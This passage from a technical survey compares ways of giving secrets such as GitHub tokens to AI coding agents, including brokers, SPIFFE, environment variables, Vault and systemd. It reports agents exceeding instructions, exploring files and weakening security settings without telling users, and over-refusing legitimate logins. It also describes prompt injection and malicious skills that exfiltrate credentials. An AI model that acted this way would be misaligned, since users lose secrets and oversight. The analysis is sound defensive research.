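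AGNTCY accepts three kinds of root from which to derive agents' identities. For an SSH key, SHADI uses the 32-byte seed inside the key rather than the whole file, because changing the passphrase rewrites the file and would change every agent's identity. For an OpenPGP key, it uses the stored material directly, so exporting the key again can change the identities derived from it. The owner may also supply a random seed, which has no published counterpart. SSH keys held in hardware security keys don't work because the hardware never reveals the private part, so an owner with this best-protected kind of SSH key has to create a less protected one for SHADI.

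The `verify-agent-identity` command repeats the calculation and compares the result with the stored keys to detect a substituted key. It needs the human owner's secret, so only the owner can run it. Other agents have a weaker check. When an agent joins a group on SLIM, AGNTCY's messaging system, SLIM verifies the agent's identifier and looks it up in a list of approved members. SLIM displays the human owner's identifier but does not verify it. AGNTCY acknowledges that a peer cannot currently prove which human an agent belongs to, and it has an open issue to fix this.

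AGNTCY also warns against treating permission to join the network as proof of who sent a message. A member with a valid network credential could present another agent's identifier, so the receiving software has to verify a signature on the message itself.

An application can also use these keys in the session check that AGNTCY's library requires before a read. Even a properly verified signature shows only that the signer has the agent's private key. SHADI keeps that key in the same store as its other secrets, and any process that obtains the key can sign as the agent. The broker's path, hash and nonce checks are still needed to establish which process is making the request.

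### SPIFFE and SPIRE: identity for server programs

Many operators of large server systems use SPIFFE and its reference implementation, SPIRE, to identify which process is making a request. SPIFFE defines how a running program, which it calls a workload, obtains a cryptographic identity. The SPIRE Agent, which is not an AI agent, runs on each server and does much the same job as SHADI's broker.

SPIRE first identifies the server. According to Palo Alto Networks, a security company, it can use evidence such as the cloud provider's ID for the machine and signatures from a TPM, a security chip. A program then connects to the SPIRE Agent through a local socket. Under SPIFFE's Workload API, the program presents no credential and its certificate request is empty, so the SPIRE Agent examines the process itself. KubeDojo's *Module 4.8*, a tutorial, lists the process ID, its control groups (the kernel's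 way of grouping processes) and the ID of its container, a packaged environment with its own files. Palo Alto Networks adds the hash of the program and the ID of the container's image, the template it started from. If these details match an entry that an operator has registered, the SPIRE Agent issues a certificate or signed token with the program's identity.

The program therefore needs no first password. This solves the bootstrap problem for each program, but not always for the server. Outside a cloud, the operator may have to supply a join token, which can be kept in a file, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*.

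Identifying a process by its container image can solve much of the interpreter problem, because the image includes the script and its libraries as well as Python. But image-based rules usually give every process in the container the same identity. If a coding agent and its test runner share a container, SPIRE may be unable to tell them apart unless the operator adds a rule about the individual program, and that rule would have the same interpreter problem.

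The program also receives its private key unencrypted, so a compromised program can copy it. SPIFFE limits the damage by giving keys a short lifetime, after which a stolen key stops working. The default is one hour, according to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts both projects.

This design has been tested in practice far more than the others compared here. Teleport's *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t* notes that SPIFFE has graduated from CNCF's development programme and that Istio, Linkerd, Envoy and HashiCorp support it. Teleport sells access-control software and has an interest in pointing out gaps, but its main objection is fair. SPIFFE can show that a program is a particular service, but it cannot show that an AI agent is acting for Alice, with limited permission, for the next thirty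 minutes. SPIFFE's adoption has been for servers calling other servers, so it is weak evidence about coding agents on laptops.

### Agent Authenticator: keys that stay in hardware

Ganesan notes that a secret in hardware is much harder to copy, and proposes an Agent Authenticator, a background service separate from the agent's account or sandbox. It would hold one private key for each pairing of an agent and an online service, in secure hardware where the machine has it. To open a pull request, for example, the agent would request the action, and the software that runs the agent would add the service's address, taken from the live encrypted connection. The authenticator would check the request against a mandate, a list of permitted services and actions that a person has signed with a passkey, and then sign the request. The service would verify the signature and issue a short-lived token that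 works only together with the agent's key.

Each signature would include an assurance level from AL0 to AL3. At AL0, software holds the key. AL1 covers an ordinary operating-system key store, or a cloud identity alone. At AL2, dedicated hardware such as Apple's Secure Enclave holds the key. At AL3, the hardware also isolates the agent's code and measures the software that runs it. Ganesan expects a developer's laptop to reach AL2. At that level, the signature shows the service how well the key is protected and who signed the mandate, but the hardware provides no evidence about which process requested the signature.

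To identify the requesting process, the authenticator would rely on process lineage, the record of which process started which. It would sign only for processes it had launched, and would check their code signatures where the operating system allows. Ganesan concedes that most desktop systems cannot attest which process asked for a signature, and that an attacker with administrator access can defeat the lineage check.

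The check also fails to exclude hostile code that the agent itself starts. Ganesan gives the install script of a compromised library as an example of hostile code on the same machine, and relies on the authenticator to refuse processes outside its lineage. But when a coding agent installs the library, the script descends from the agent and so is inside the lineage. The script still could not copy the key, and the mandate would limit its actions, but it might be able to get signatures for anything the mandate permits without human approval.

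The design is untested. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, reports no measurements and describes the security analysis as informal. Ganesan predicts, as a qualitative judgment, that the design would have blocked or contained five real incidents, including the Nx attack. Ganesan plans versions for Linux and macOS and a formal proof of the protocol's main properties.

### The right process with the wrong instructions

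None of these checks prevents misuse through prompt injection. An agent that is allowed to read the GitHub token might request it because of a stranger's comment in a bug report. That request can still meet every condition in the release rule, in which case the broker releases the token. The rule doesn't check the reason for a request, and the operating system doesn't record it.

SPIRE would issue a certificate to the same agent, and the Agent Authenticator would sign any request within the mandate. Ganesan accepts that someone who controls the text an agent reads can still misuse the services the mandate permits.

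An agent can exceed its instructions even without an attacker. Rashidi describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios that measured how often coding agents took actions nobody had requested. On Claude Code, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorized to do. The agent had permission for all of these actions, so checking its identity would not have stopped any of them.

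Ganesan's design would send each high-risk action to a person's phone for approval, and the approval would cover only that action. This at least shows the action to someone who knows what the agent was supposed to be doing. But it depends on that person reading the prompt, and Ganesan warns that people who receive too many prompts may stop reading them.

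## Explicit disclosure: giving the agent the secret itself

Explicit disclosure gives the agent process the secret itself. Once a launcher has checked that it is about to start the developer's coding agent, giving the agent the GitHub token is the simplest way to let it open a pull request. AGNTCY calls this mode "compatibility-oriented" because SHADI offers it mainly for programs that can't receive a secret any other way.

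### From the keychain to an environment variable

In SHADI, the operator configures disclosure with the policy entry `process_inject_keychain`. The entry gives a program's full path and the names of a keychain secret and an environment variable. In AGNTCY's sample policy, `secops-agent` receives an API token in `SECOPS_TOKEN`. For the pull-request task, the operator would list the coding agent's path, the GitHub token's name in the keychain and `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

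When the developer starts the agent, SHADI compares the path of the program it is about to launch with the path in the entry. If they match, SHADI reads the token from the keychain, puts it in the agent's environment and starts the agent in a sandbox. It reads the token before starting the sandbox because a sandboxed program often cannot reach the keychain. The agent never has to request the token, so this mode needs no broker or nonce.

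Limiting the token to launches of one program is clearly better than exporting it in a shell's startup file, which gives it to every program the developer runs from a terminal. SHADI's command-line flag for the same purpose, `--inject-keychain`, is looser because it takes a secret and a variable but no program, so SHADI discloses the secret to whatever command the operator launches.

SHADI's control over the token ends when the agent starts. An environment has no access rules for individual variables, so any code in the agent process can read `GITHUB_TOKEN`, including a plugin unrelated to GitHub.

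An agent can also receive a readable secret without using environment variables. AGNTCY's demonstration agent, SecOps, fetches a GitHub token through SHADI's Python library, collects security alerts from GitHub, edits the affected files and can open pull requests. Its child processes don't automatically inherit a token fetched this way, but the agent process holds the token in readable form.

### Who else receives a copy

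A secret in an environment variable is copied as soon as the agent does any work. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists the programs that inherit a secret from Claude Code's environment. They include the shell commands it runs, sandboxed or not, and its hooks, which are commands the user has set to run automatically at certain moments. They also include local MCP servers, programs that offer the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol.

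If the developer has added an MCP server that searches documentation, that server, like the test runner, now has a token that can write to the developer's repository. SHADI's sandbox does not prevent this. It restricts file and network access for the agent's child processes as well, but they still inherit the variable.

Programs outside the agent's process tree may also be able to read the token. On Linux, a process can normally read the initial environment of another process run by the same user. Docker warns in its comparison of ways to supply secrets that anyone who can run `docker inspect`, which prints a container's settings, can see the container's environment variables.

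Moving secrets out of project files and into a running program's environment stops the agent from finding them by accident while it looks through the files. Infisical, which sells a secrets manager, claims that the move removes the agent's access path entirely. That may be true if the program runs under another account or in another container. It is false if the agent starts the program, because the agent can use the same command to run `printenv` and read the result.

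An environment also tends to hold secrets for many services. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a script can read them all without opening a file, so file-access logs will not reveal the theft. If the token leaks, an investigator may therefore be unable to tell which of the agent's child processes took it.

### How the token reaches the model

A program can print the token into the model's context without an attacker's involvement. For example, if GitHub rejects the agent's upload, the model might print all the environment variables to check whether the token is set. If a test fails, the test runner might print the complete request, including the header that carries the token.

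Agents search widely when something breaks. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) exposed agents to harmless errors, such as missing files and unavailable web pages. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agents did something graded as medium or high severity, such as exploring unrelated files or weakening a security setting. They did not tell the user about half of this behaviour. When four agent programs running GPT-5 had to open a file that did not exist, they explored local files outside the task in 53 of 72 runs. A language model did much of the grading, and the experiment measured overreach in general, not leaked tokens. Still, an agent searching this widely could plausibly run `printenv` and expose a token by accident.

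Once the token is in the context, the agent resends it to the model's provider at every later step. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) says that providers may retain, log or cache these transcripts even when they do not train on them. Claude Code also keeps a plain-text transcript on the developer's disk. If a script fails because it can't find the variable that holds the token, the model may write the token directly into the script. If the agent then commits the script with the rest of the change and uploads it to a public repository, anyone can read the token. Deleting the token in a later commit leaves the old version in the project's history.

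The danger in disclosure comes from an approved agent that prints a token it is entitled to have. AGNTCY's list of threats includes an entry stating that SHADI stops "accidental logging of secrets by non-verified sessions", but this does not cover approved agents, and a session that fails verification should never receive the token.

The same list marks theft of a secret from inside the sandbox as "Blocked" when the sandbox also blocks the network. But an agent that opens pull requests needs the network. If the operator allows only `api.github.com` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, SHADI's default rules on macOS and Linux still allow that port on every host, because the kernel features it relies on cannot match host names. The optional `--watch-policy` mode sends connections through a proxy that does check names. Even then, the agent could post the token in a public comment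 on GitHub, which is an approved host.

### Files, arguments and the chat window

A plain-text file is the most common alternative to an environment variable. Developers often keep tokens in a file called `.env` in the project and add it to `.gitignore`, a list of files that git leaves out of commits. This helps keep the file from being uploaded, but it doesn't stop a program from reading it. UT Austin's lecture slides on protecting secrets list the belief that `.gitignore` makes the file safe as a popular misunderstanding. An agent that opens `.env` to learn how the project is configured brings every secret in it into the context. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* describes the same problem with MCP servers, whose users often keep credentials in `.env` or a plain-text configuration file. Attackers search the internet for exposed `.env` files.

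A sandbox can block access to a particular file but not to a particular variable, which is the one advantage of files. Docker recommends mounting secrets as in-memory files for production, which keeps them out of `docker inspect` output. But an agent that runs inside the container and has permission to read the mounted file can print its contents as easily as it can print a variable.

Command-line arguments are worse than either. On many systems, other local programs can see them in the list of running processes. For this reason, AGNTCY accepts the passphrase for an SSH key in an environment variable but not as an argument. Xia and Park describe a debugging session in which a command that lists running processes printed another program's full command line. That command line contained a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, written in as a fallback value, so the key became part of the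 transcript. A scanner that looked for simple assignments such as `api_key=...` would have missed it.

If the developer pastes the token into the chat, the model has to repeat it in every command that needs it, so the token usually becomes a command-line argument too. With an environment variable, the model can write `$GITHUB_TOKEN` instead, and the shell substitutes the value when the command runs.

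### Why developers still use it

Most existing tools read secrets from the environment or a file. Solace's Agent Mesh, a framework for connecting agents, is typical. According to Solace's *Managing Secrets*, users supply the keys for model providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI in environment variables, and every component reads its messaging password from another environment variable. Some settings can read a secret from a file instead, but most cannot. To keep all secrets out of the environment, an operator would have to change the framework or put another program between it and the services it uses.

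A program can receive a secret from SHADI's broker only if the program, or a wrapper around it, includes code to request it. An environment variable needs no such code and works in almost every programming language. AGNTCY advises operators to use disclosure only if a demonstration or workload "truly needs the secret in the parent process", but a lot of software currently does.

### Leaks in 17,022 agent skills

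An agent skill is a package that adds an ability to an agent, such as reading a calendar. It contains written instructions, which the agent program puts in the model's context, and often scripts, which run with the user's access to files and environment variables. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these packages expose credentials.

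The researchers took a snapshot of the skill marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026 and drew a random sample of 17,022 of its 170,226 skills. A keyword search for credential names and formats eliminated about half of the sample. In the remaining skills' instructions, they looked for passages that combined a credential with a verb such as "send" or "log", and for wording typical of prompt injection. In the code, they looked for credentials that a script passed to a function that prints text, writes a file or contacts a server. This left 3,156 skills.

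The researchers then ran each of these skills with Claude Code in an isolated container. They supplied fake credentials through environment variables, configuration files and arguments, and marked each one so they could trace any leak to a particular skill. Each skill ran three times on its normal task and three times on material containing a hidden instruction to reveal the key. They kept a skill for review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two normal runs or one hostile run.

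Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that met this standard. In 907, sending the credential was part of the advertised job, as when a weather skill sends its key to the weather service. The reviewers classed 437 of the rest as negligent and 83 as malicious, a total of 520 affected skills, or 3.1% of the sample.

Chen and colleagues counted 1,708 separate issues in the 520 skills, because one script can leak a credential in several places. Of these, 1,371 were in the negligent skills and 337 in the malicious ones. Printing credentials, mostly in leftover debugging messages, accounts for 1,007 of the negligent issues, which is 73.5% of that group and 59% of all issues. The researchers found this fault in 352 skills, about 2% of the sample. That count is more useful than either percentage of issues to a developer who wants to know how likely a skill is to have the fault.

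These scripts were often harmless when only their author ran them, because the message scrolled away in the terminal. An agent program captures the same message and gives it to the model. One skill for Google's office tools printed its access tokens this way, and the researchers confirmed that a prompt injection could extract them.

The 3.1% figure is more likely to be too low than too high for SkillsMP. The code analysis handled only Python and JavaScript and did not follow secrets that a script copied into another variable. The container also stopped each run after two minutes. The figure counts every available skill equally, regardless of how many people use it, so one popular skill could matter more than hundreds that nobody installs.

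Chen and colleagues' claim that 466 of the 520 affected skills (90%) leak during normal execution is harder to accept. By their own account, only 283 (54%) leaked in two or more of the three normal runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one normal run and qualified because they leaked under attack. They also count a credential as leaked when it reaches somewhere it does not belong, such as the model context, and an attacker usually still has to get it out.

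The study also found credentials written directly into 107 skills, where anyone who downloads the skill can read them. About 72% of these cases had signs of AI assistance in the project's history, which fits the worry that models copy secrets into code. But we can't tell whether AI assistance made the fault more likely without the same figure for skills without embedded credentials. Deleting the credentials did not fully solve the problem, because the old values survived in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

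### Thefts from developers' machines

Some attackers steal secrets through a skill's code, without manipulating the model. Among the 83 malicious skills, Chen and colleagues found one that offered weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker. The marketplace removed all 83 after the researchers reported them. The researchers tested these skills with fake credentials, so the study does not show how many people lost real ones.

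The attackers who compromised the build tool Nx in 2025 stole developers' credentials without having to break any encryption, because programs running under the developers' accounts could already read those credentials.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a more recent campaign, which Zenity Labs, a security research group, reported in July 2026. The attackers targeted cloud tokens, package manager credentials, container configuration and project environment files. A coding agent needs these to build and publish software, so they are likely to be on any machine where a developer has set one up to do that.

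### Agents that give passwords to the wrong website

An agent that can read a credential may also hand it over. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with phishing, in which an attacker imitates a trusted service to collect passwords. The agent could read the user's account details in every test, so the benchmark measures how well an agent protects credentials it already holds. It does not compare disclosure with other ways of delivering secrets.

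The researchers built fictional banks, shops and other services and tested seven models in three settings. The directed setting has 512 scenarios, in which the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to log in. The autonomous setting has 256, in which the agent sorts an inbox and nobody asks it to log in to anything. In both settings, half the scenarios are phishing and half are legitimate. The recovery setting has 1,024 scenarios, most of them phishing messages about a real task that the user needs to complete.

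A leak means that the agent submitted account details to a destination that was not entitled to them. A false refusal means that it submitted nothing on a legitimate site. The results for six of the models, in percent, were:

| Model | Leaks, directed | False refusals, directed | Leaks, autonomous | False refusals, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
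| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 |

The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked in 76.7% of the directed phishing cases, the highest rate of any model. Opus 4.8 appears far safer in the autonomous setting than in the directed one, but it had mostly stopped logging in anywhere and left 88.3% of the legitimate requests undone. The user had asked it to sort the mail, so telling the user about a request could be more appropriate than acting on it, but the benchmark counts that as a false refusal.

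The directed leak rates also count both sending the password to an impostor and sending it to the service's correct domain over an unencrypted connection, where somebody on the network could read it. The unencrypted connections make up one eighth of the phishing cases, and Opus 4.8 submitted the password in 90.6% of them. Averaged over the other seven kinds of phishing, Opus 4.8's leak rate is about 23%, and Sonnet 5's is about 10%.

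Telling the agent the service's official domain and instructing it to compare that with the page's domain helped a lot. In the directed setting, this cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4% and its false refusals from 25.0% to 1.6%. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. Opus 4.8 still leaked in 12.0% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 12.5%. Unencrypted connections probably explain most of the remaining leaks, since 12.5% of the cases had the correct domain but an unencrypted connection.

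In the recovery setting, the agent had to ignore the phishing link, find the real site and log in there without leaking anything. This was possible in 672 cases. Success in those cases ranged from 0% for Opus 4.8 to 27.7% for GPT-5-mini, which also leaked in 10.4% of them. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing. In a larger set of 768 cases that included those 672, it referred 722 to the user and ignored the rest. This would frustrate a user who wanted the bill paid, but few would risk a leaked password for an agent that only sometimes pays it.

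### Starting the agent with a clean environment

A developer who can't avoid disclosure can still reduce the number of secrets in the agent's environment. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for an open-source framework that uses Claude Code, describes a wrapper called `claude-iso` that removes variables that look like credentials, including GitHub and Amazon tokens, before Claude Code starts. This helps with secrets the agent would otherwise inherit by accident, such as a cloud token the developer exported months ago and forgot. It doesn't help with a token the agent needs, because if the wrapper removes `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the test runner and curl can't read it.

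Apache Magpie solves this for GitHub by letting `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, run outside the sandbox and read its token from a file. A separate rule stops the agent's file reader from opening that file, and the sandbox stops the agent's other commands from reading it. But `gh` also has a command that prints its token, so the operator has to block that too. Blocking a command by name is weak protection. Apache Magpie calls its own rules of this kind only advisory, because an agent can run the same program through another one or put it later in a chain of commands.

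Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment also doesn't protect those in a `.env` file that the agent can open in the project folder. Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands it runs but not its built-in tool for reading files.

When the `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` setting is on, Claude Code removes credentials from the environment of every program it starts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, it identifies them by the variable's name or the form of its value, so it can miss a secret whose name and format are both unusual. It also deliberately leaves GitHub tokens in place, probably because so many developers' tools need them. In the pull-request task, the test runner would therefore still inherit the token.

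### Redacting what the model reads

Chen and colleagues recommend that agent programs remove credentials from tool output before the model sees it. A credential is hard to recognise when a program has encoded it or split it across two lines.

Xia and Park tested this on 200 simulated sessions containing 852 planted credentials. The strongest baseline replaced each credential it recognised with a label for its type. It still leaked 23.5% of the credentials, because pieces left in the text were enough to reconstruct them. Their own program, SlotGuard, leaked none. It replaces a secret with a fake one in the same format, keeps track of related fragments during the session, and puts the original back when a local command needs it.

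Redaction can also damage the agent's work. On a set of 200 tasks, four models succeeded between 93.5% and 100% of the time with the original text. When generic labels replaced the sensitive values, success fell to 2.5% for every model. With SlotGuard, it was between 89.5% and 100%. The drop to 2.5% would probably have been much smaller if the generic filter had removed only credentials, because it also replaced file paths, and an agent can do very little without those.

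These results come from tests that SlotGuard's developers ran on artificial data, and the developers acknowledge that the program may miss some secrets. They designed it to protect against a model provider that works correctly but may keep what it receives. They assume that the local machine is trustworthy, so a malicious test library can still read the real token from the environment and send it away without printing anything. If a prompt injection makes the model put the fake token in a command that contacts an attacker, SlotGuard might also replace it with the real one before the command runs.

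Developers also use scanners that search repositories for secrets and can catch a token that the model has written into a script, ideally before the agent uploads it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that these scanners examine stored files, while an agent may leak a secret in temporary output that nobody saves. Developers therefore can't tell from a clean scan whether a secret has already gone to the model's provider. Tokens that expire quickly limit the harm from such a leak but do not prevent it.

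### Telling the model to keep the secret

The easiest remedy is to write "do not read or reveal secrets" in the agent's instructions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* calls this "a preference, not enforcement", and *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that nobody should rely on a model to enforce secrecy.

*CredLeakBench* suggests that general advice achieves little. When Ahmed and colleagues told the models to act safely and use good judgment in the directed setting, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell only from 71.9% to 70.3%, and Opus 4.8's rose from 46.9% to 53.6%. In the autonomous setting, some models did better with a detailed rule that let the agent enter account details only on a service's official domains, which the researchers supplied. With this rule, GPT-5.6-luna leaked less and completed more legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak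 rate fell from 16.7% to 6.2%, but its false refusals rose from 31.2% to 87.5%.

Suspicion from the user had a stronger effect. When users asked the agent to check the site before logging in, GPT-5-mini's leak rate in the directed setting was 9.4%, compared with 59.9% for a neutral request. But it also failed to log in to 46.9% of the legitimate sites, compared with none for a neutral request.

Instructions to the model also do nothing to prevent wrong-process disclosure, because a malicious library can take the token without involving the model.

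## Process-scoped delivery: handing the secret to one named program

A malicious library in the project's tests can take the GitHub token because the test runner inherits the agent's environment. Process-scoped delivery keeps the token out of that environment. SHADI starts the coding agent with a nonce and the address of a broker, and the agent uses them to fetch the token once. The test runner still inherits the nonce and the address, but the broker should refuse its request.

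### The policy entry

The operator sets this up with a `process_trusted_secret` rule. For the pull-request task, it could look like this:

```json
"process_trusted_secret": [
  {
    "program": "/Users/dev/bin/coding-agent",
    "key": "github/token",
    "name": "github-token",
    "fd_env": "GITHUB_TOKEN_FD",
    "exec_sha256": "(64 hexadecimal digits)"
  }
]
```

`program` is the full path of the program that may receive the token, and `key` is the token's name in the keychain. `fd_env` is the environment variable in which SHADI puts the broker's address. The "fd" stands for file descriptor and dates from an earlier design. AGNTCY's *CLI Reference* warns developers that the value may no longer be a file descriptor. `name` labels the delivery and, on the command line, links the separate flags that set the secret, the program and the variable. If the operator supplies the optional `exec_sha256`,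 SHADI hashes the program's file and refuses to launch the program if the hash doesn't match.

SHADI ignores any rule whose path does not match the program it is launching. If the operator mistypes the path, the agent starts normally but without a token, which is at least a safe failure.

### One fetch, step by step

SHADI works out which rules apply before it starts the agent. It follows any links in the agent's path to find the real file, compares that file's path with `program` and checks the hash. It then opens a temporary Unix domain socket for the broker and adds only the sandbox permissions the agent needs to reach it. AGNTCY says that on macOS, SHADI allows local sockets only for launches that need this kind of delivery.

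The agent starts with the socket's address in `GITHUB_TOKEN_FD` and the nonce in `GITHUB_TOKEN_FD_NONCE`. It connects and presents the nonce. The broker checks the nonce and confirms that the request comes from the process SHADI launched and that this process is still running the approved program. It then sends the token and closes the channel. In AGNTCY's diagram of the delegated version of this exchange, the broker reads the secret from the store only after these checks pass.

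Identifying the requester is easier here than for a general-purpose broker, because SHADI started the agent and already has its process ID. On Unix-like systems, the kernel can't reassign that ID until SHADI, as the parent, has collected the agent's exit status. An install script that the agent runs has a different ID, so the broker can refuse it even though the script inherited the nonce. A second copy of the agent program would fail for the same reason.

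The program must be written or adapted for SHADI to carry out this exchange. In one of AGNTCY's examples, the command-line flags name `/usr/bin/curl` as the recipient of a GitHub token, but standard curl doesn't implement SHADI's protocol. It would ignore the two variables and contact GitHub without the token. The example still shows the syntax of these flags, which AGNTCY offers mainly for testing.

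### Why SHADI stopped passing an open descriptor

SHADI previously delivered the secret through an inherited file descriptor. A file descriptor is a small number that a process on a Unix-like system uses to refer to one of its open files or connections. A launcher can put the token into a pipe, start the agent with the reading end open as descriptor 3, and set `GITHUB_TOKEN_FD` to 3. The agent then reads the token from that descriptor.

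This simple method keeps the token out of the environment, and a pipe's contents can be read only once. The method's weakness is that an open descriptor belongs to the process, not to the program running in it, so it normally stays open when the process calls `exec` to load another program. A launcher can mark a descriptor to close on `exec`, but not here, because the launcher itself uses `exec` to load the agent and the descriptor has to stay open through that call.

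Suppose `coding-agent` is a small program that looks for an installed copy of Node and then calls `exec` to replace itself with Node. An attacker puts a fake `node` where the program looks first. The fake then runs in the approved process and can read the still-unread token from descriptor 3, and SHADI has no further chance to check anything.

With the one-time fetch, the fake `node` still inherits the address and the nonce, because environment variables normally survive `exec`, but the broker refuses its request. The real Node would fail the same check, so an operator whose agent starts this way has to make SHADI launch Node directly and name Node in the rule.

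### The inherited handle on Windows

On Windows, SHADI still passes the secret through something the program inherits, in this case a handle, which is roughly the Windows counterpart of a file descriptor. AGNTCY calls the protocol `consume-close-v1`, which suggests that the program reads the secret and then closes the handle. SHADI checks the path and the optional hash before launch, but it can't check who reads the secret, because the program doesn't have to request it.

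A Windows process cannot replace its own program as a process on a Unix-like system can, so the trick with the fake `node` doesn't work in the same form. But if the program starts a child with handle inheritance switched on before it has read the secret, the child can get a copy of the handle. The program can avoid this by reading the secret and closing the handle before it starts anything else.

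AGNTCY describes inherited handles and environment variables as compatibility mechanisms and says its documentation should label both as disclosure. The label is fair, since in both cases SHADI hands over the secret without checking the process that finally reads it. On Windows, the handle is still the better choice of the two because a program can close it as soon as it has the token, while an environment variable stays readable for the whole session and passes to child processes by default.

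### What a single release achieves

Once the broker has released the token, the address and the nonce are useless, even if the agent runs `printenv` and the model copies them into a public comment.

A thief can still fetch the token first. This is most likely to be a malicious plugin, because code that the agent has loaded runs in the agent's process and passes all the broker's checks. If the plugin requests the token before the agent's own code does, the agent's request fails, which is a sign that the token was taken.

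The warning is easy to miss. The agent may report only that it could not log in to GitHub, and the developer may just restart it. A bug that makes the agent fetch the token twice produces the same symptom. A better-written plugin can avoid causing a failure by intercepting the agent's own fetch, keeping a copy of the token and returning the original.

Single release also has drawbacks. If the agent uploads a branch now and opens the pull request an hour later, it has to keep the token in memory for that hour because it can't fetch the token again. If a short-lived token expires in the middle of a task, the broker has already closed the channel, so the developer has to relaunch the agent or find another way to supply a new token.

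### Vault's single-use wrapping tokens

Vault, HashiCorp's server for storing secrets and issuing them to programs, has a more developed version of this alarm. HashiCorp's *Response wrapping* covers cases where one program collects a secret for another. In its *Vault Response Wrapping Makes The "Secret Zero" Challenge A Piece Of Cake*, for example, the build server Jenkins delivers a token to an application. Any program that relays a secret in plain text may also write it to a log.

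To avoid this, the build server asks Vault for a wrapped response with a set lifetime, such as 15 seconds. Vault stores the real response under a new single-use token and returns only that token. The build server passes the token to the application, which exchanges it with Vault for the secret. If a thief has already used the token, the application's attempt fails.

HashiCorp gives the application a procedure for detecting a stolen token. If the token never arrives, someone may have intercepted it, and the application should raise an alert. If it does arrive, the application first looks it up, without consuming it, to see whether it is still valid and which request in Vault created it.

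The token's recorded origin matters because a thief can unwrap the secret, read it, wrap it again and pass on the new token. The new token works normally, but its origin will often be Vault's wrapping function instead of the expected path. For ordinary stored secrets, the application should compare the whole path, because if it expects `secret/foo` but checks only for `secret/`, it will accept a substitute from `secret/bar`.

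An exchange can fail without theft, for example if the application starts slowly and the token expires first. HashiCorp therefore recommends checking Vault's audit logs to find out whether anyone unwrapped the token. AGNTCY describes no comparable expiry time, lookup or log for SHADI's channel, so a developer has less information to explain a failed fetch.

SHADI is stricter than Vault about which program may collect the secret. Vault's wrapping token is a bearer token, so the first program to present it gets the secret. A nonce stolen from SHADI is useless to any process other than the intended one. But SHADI's check requires the broker and the requester to run under the same kernel, so it can't replace wrapping when the secret has to travel between machines.

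Both systems can only report a theft after it has happened, and somebody still has to revoke the credential. Vault makes revocation easier when the wrapped secret is a Vault token. The program that requested the wrapping gets an identifier that lets it manage the token without seeing it.

### systemd's service credentials

On most Linux distributions, systemd starts background services and can give them secrets. An operator can run the coding agent as a service and add a line such as `LoadCredential=github:/etc/github-token` to its configuration. When the service starts, systemd puts the token in a file and gives the agent the path of the file's directory in the `CREDENTIALS_DIRECTORY` environment variable. The agent can read the file any number of times until the service stops.

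The agent can read the credential repeatedly, so it can discard its copy between the upload and the pull request instead of keeping it throughout, as SHADI's single release would require. The operator can also encrypt the stored credential with a key that depends on the machine's security chip, so a thief who copies it can't decrypt it elsewhere. After decryption, systemd keeps the credential in memory that Linux does not swap out to disk.

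systemd's developers point out that credentials, unlike environment variables, do not pass down the process tree, and that the kernel checks every access. This helps a coding agent less than it seems to. The kernel checks which user is opening the file, and the test runner normally runs as the same user as the agent. It also inherits the path in `CREDENTIALS_DIRECTORY`. A malicious library can therefore open the file, and so can a `cat` command that a stranger has placed in a bug report and the agent runs.

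The design separates services from each other, which suits a web server and a database on the same machine. To keep the token from the test runner, the operator would have to run the tests as a different service under a different account.

systemd can also fetch a credential from a Unix domain socket, which makes it look more like SHADI's broker. In *fileio*, a change to systemd's source code, the developers made systemd connect from a socket address that includes the names of the service and the credential. The program at the other end can then decide what to send. However, systemd makes this request when the service starts, so the program can't check which process will later read the file.

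### The token in the agent's memory

After the fetch, the token is plain text in the agent's memory, where any code in the process can read it. This is easy in Python, because a library can read other modules' variables. AGNTCY lists exposure in memory as "Mitigated", but several other threats as "Stopped".

SHADI overwrites secrets in memory after use, but it can overwrite only its own copies. When the broker sends the token, the kernel copies it into the agent's memory, which the broker doesn't control. A Python agent typically receives the token as a `bytes` object, decodes it into a `str`, and creates another `str` when it adds "Bearer" in front for the request header. The web library converts the header back into bytes, and the encryption library makes another copy.

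Python doesn't let a program change a `bytes` or `str` object after creating it, so the agent has no supported way to overwrite these copies. Python frees the memory once the agent stops using them, but the old characters usually remain there until other data overwrites them. A programmer can receive the token in a `bytearray`, which is mutable, and fill it with zeros afterwards, but that doesn't erase the copies that the libraries made.

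Child programs such as git do not get the agent's memory. A new process on a Unix-like system may begin as a copy of its parent, but loading git replaces the copied memory. If the agent instead creates a Python worker process by copying itself, without loading another program, the worker starts with everything the agent had in memory, including the token.

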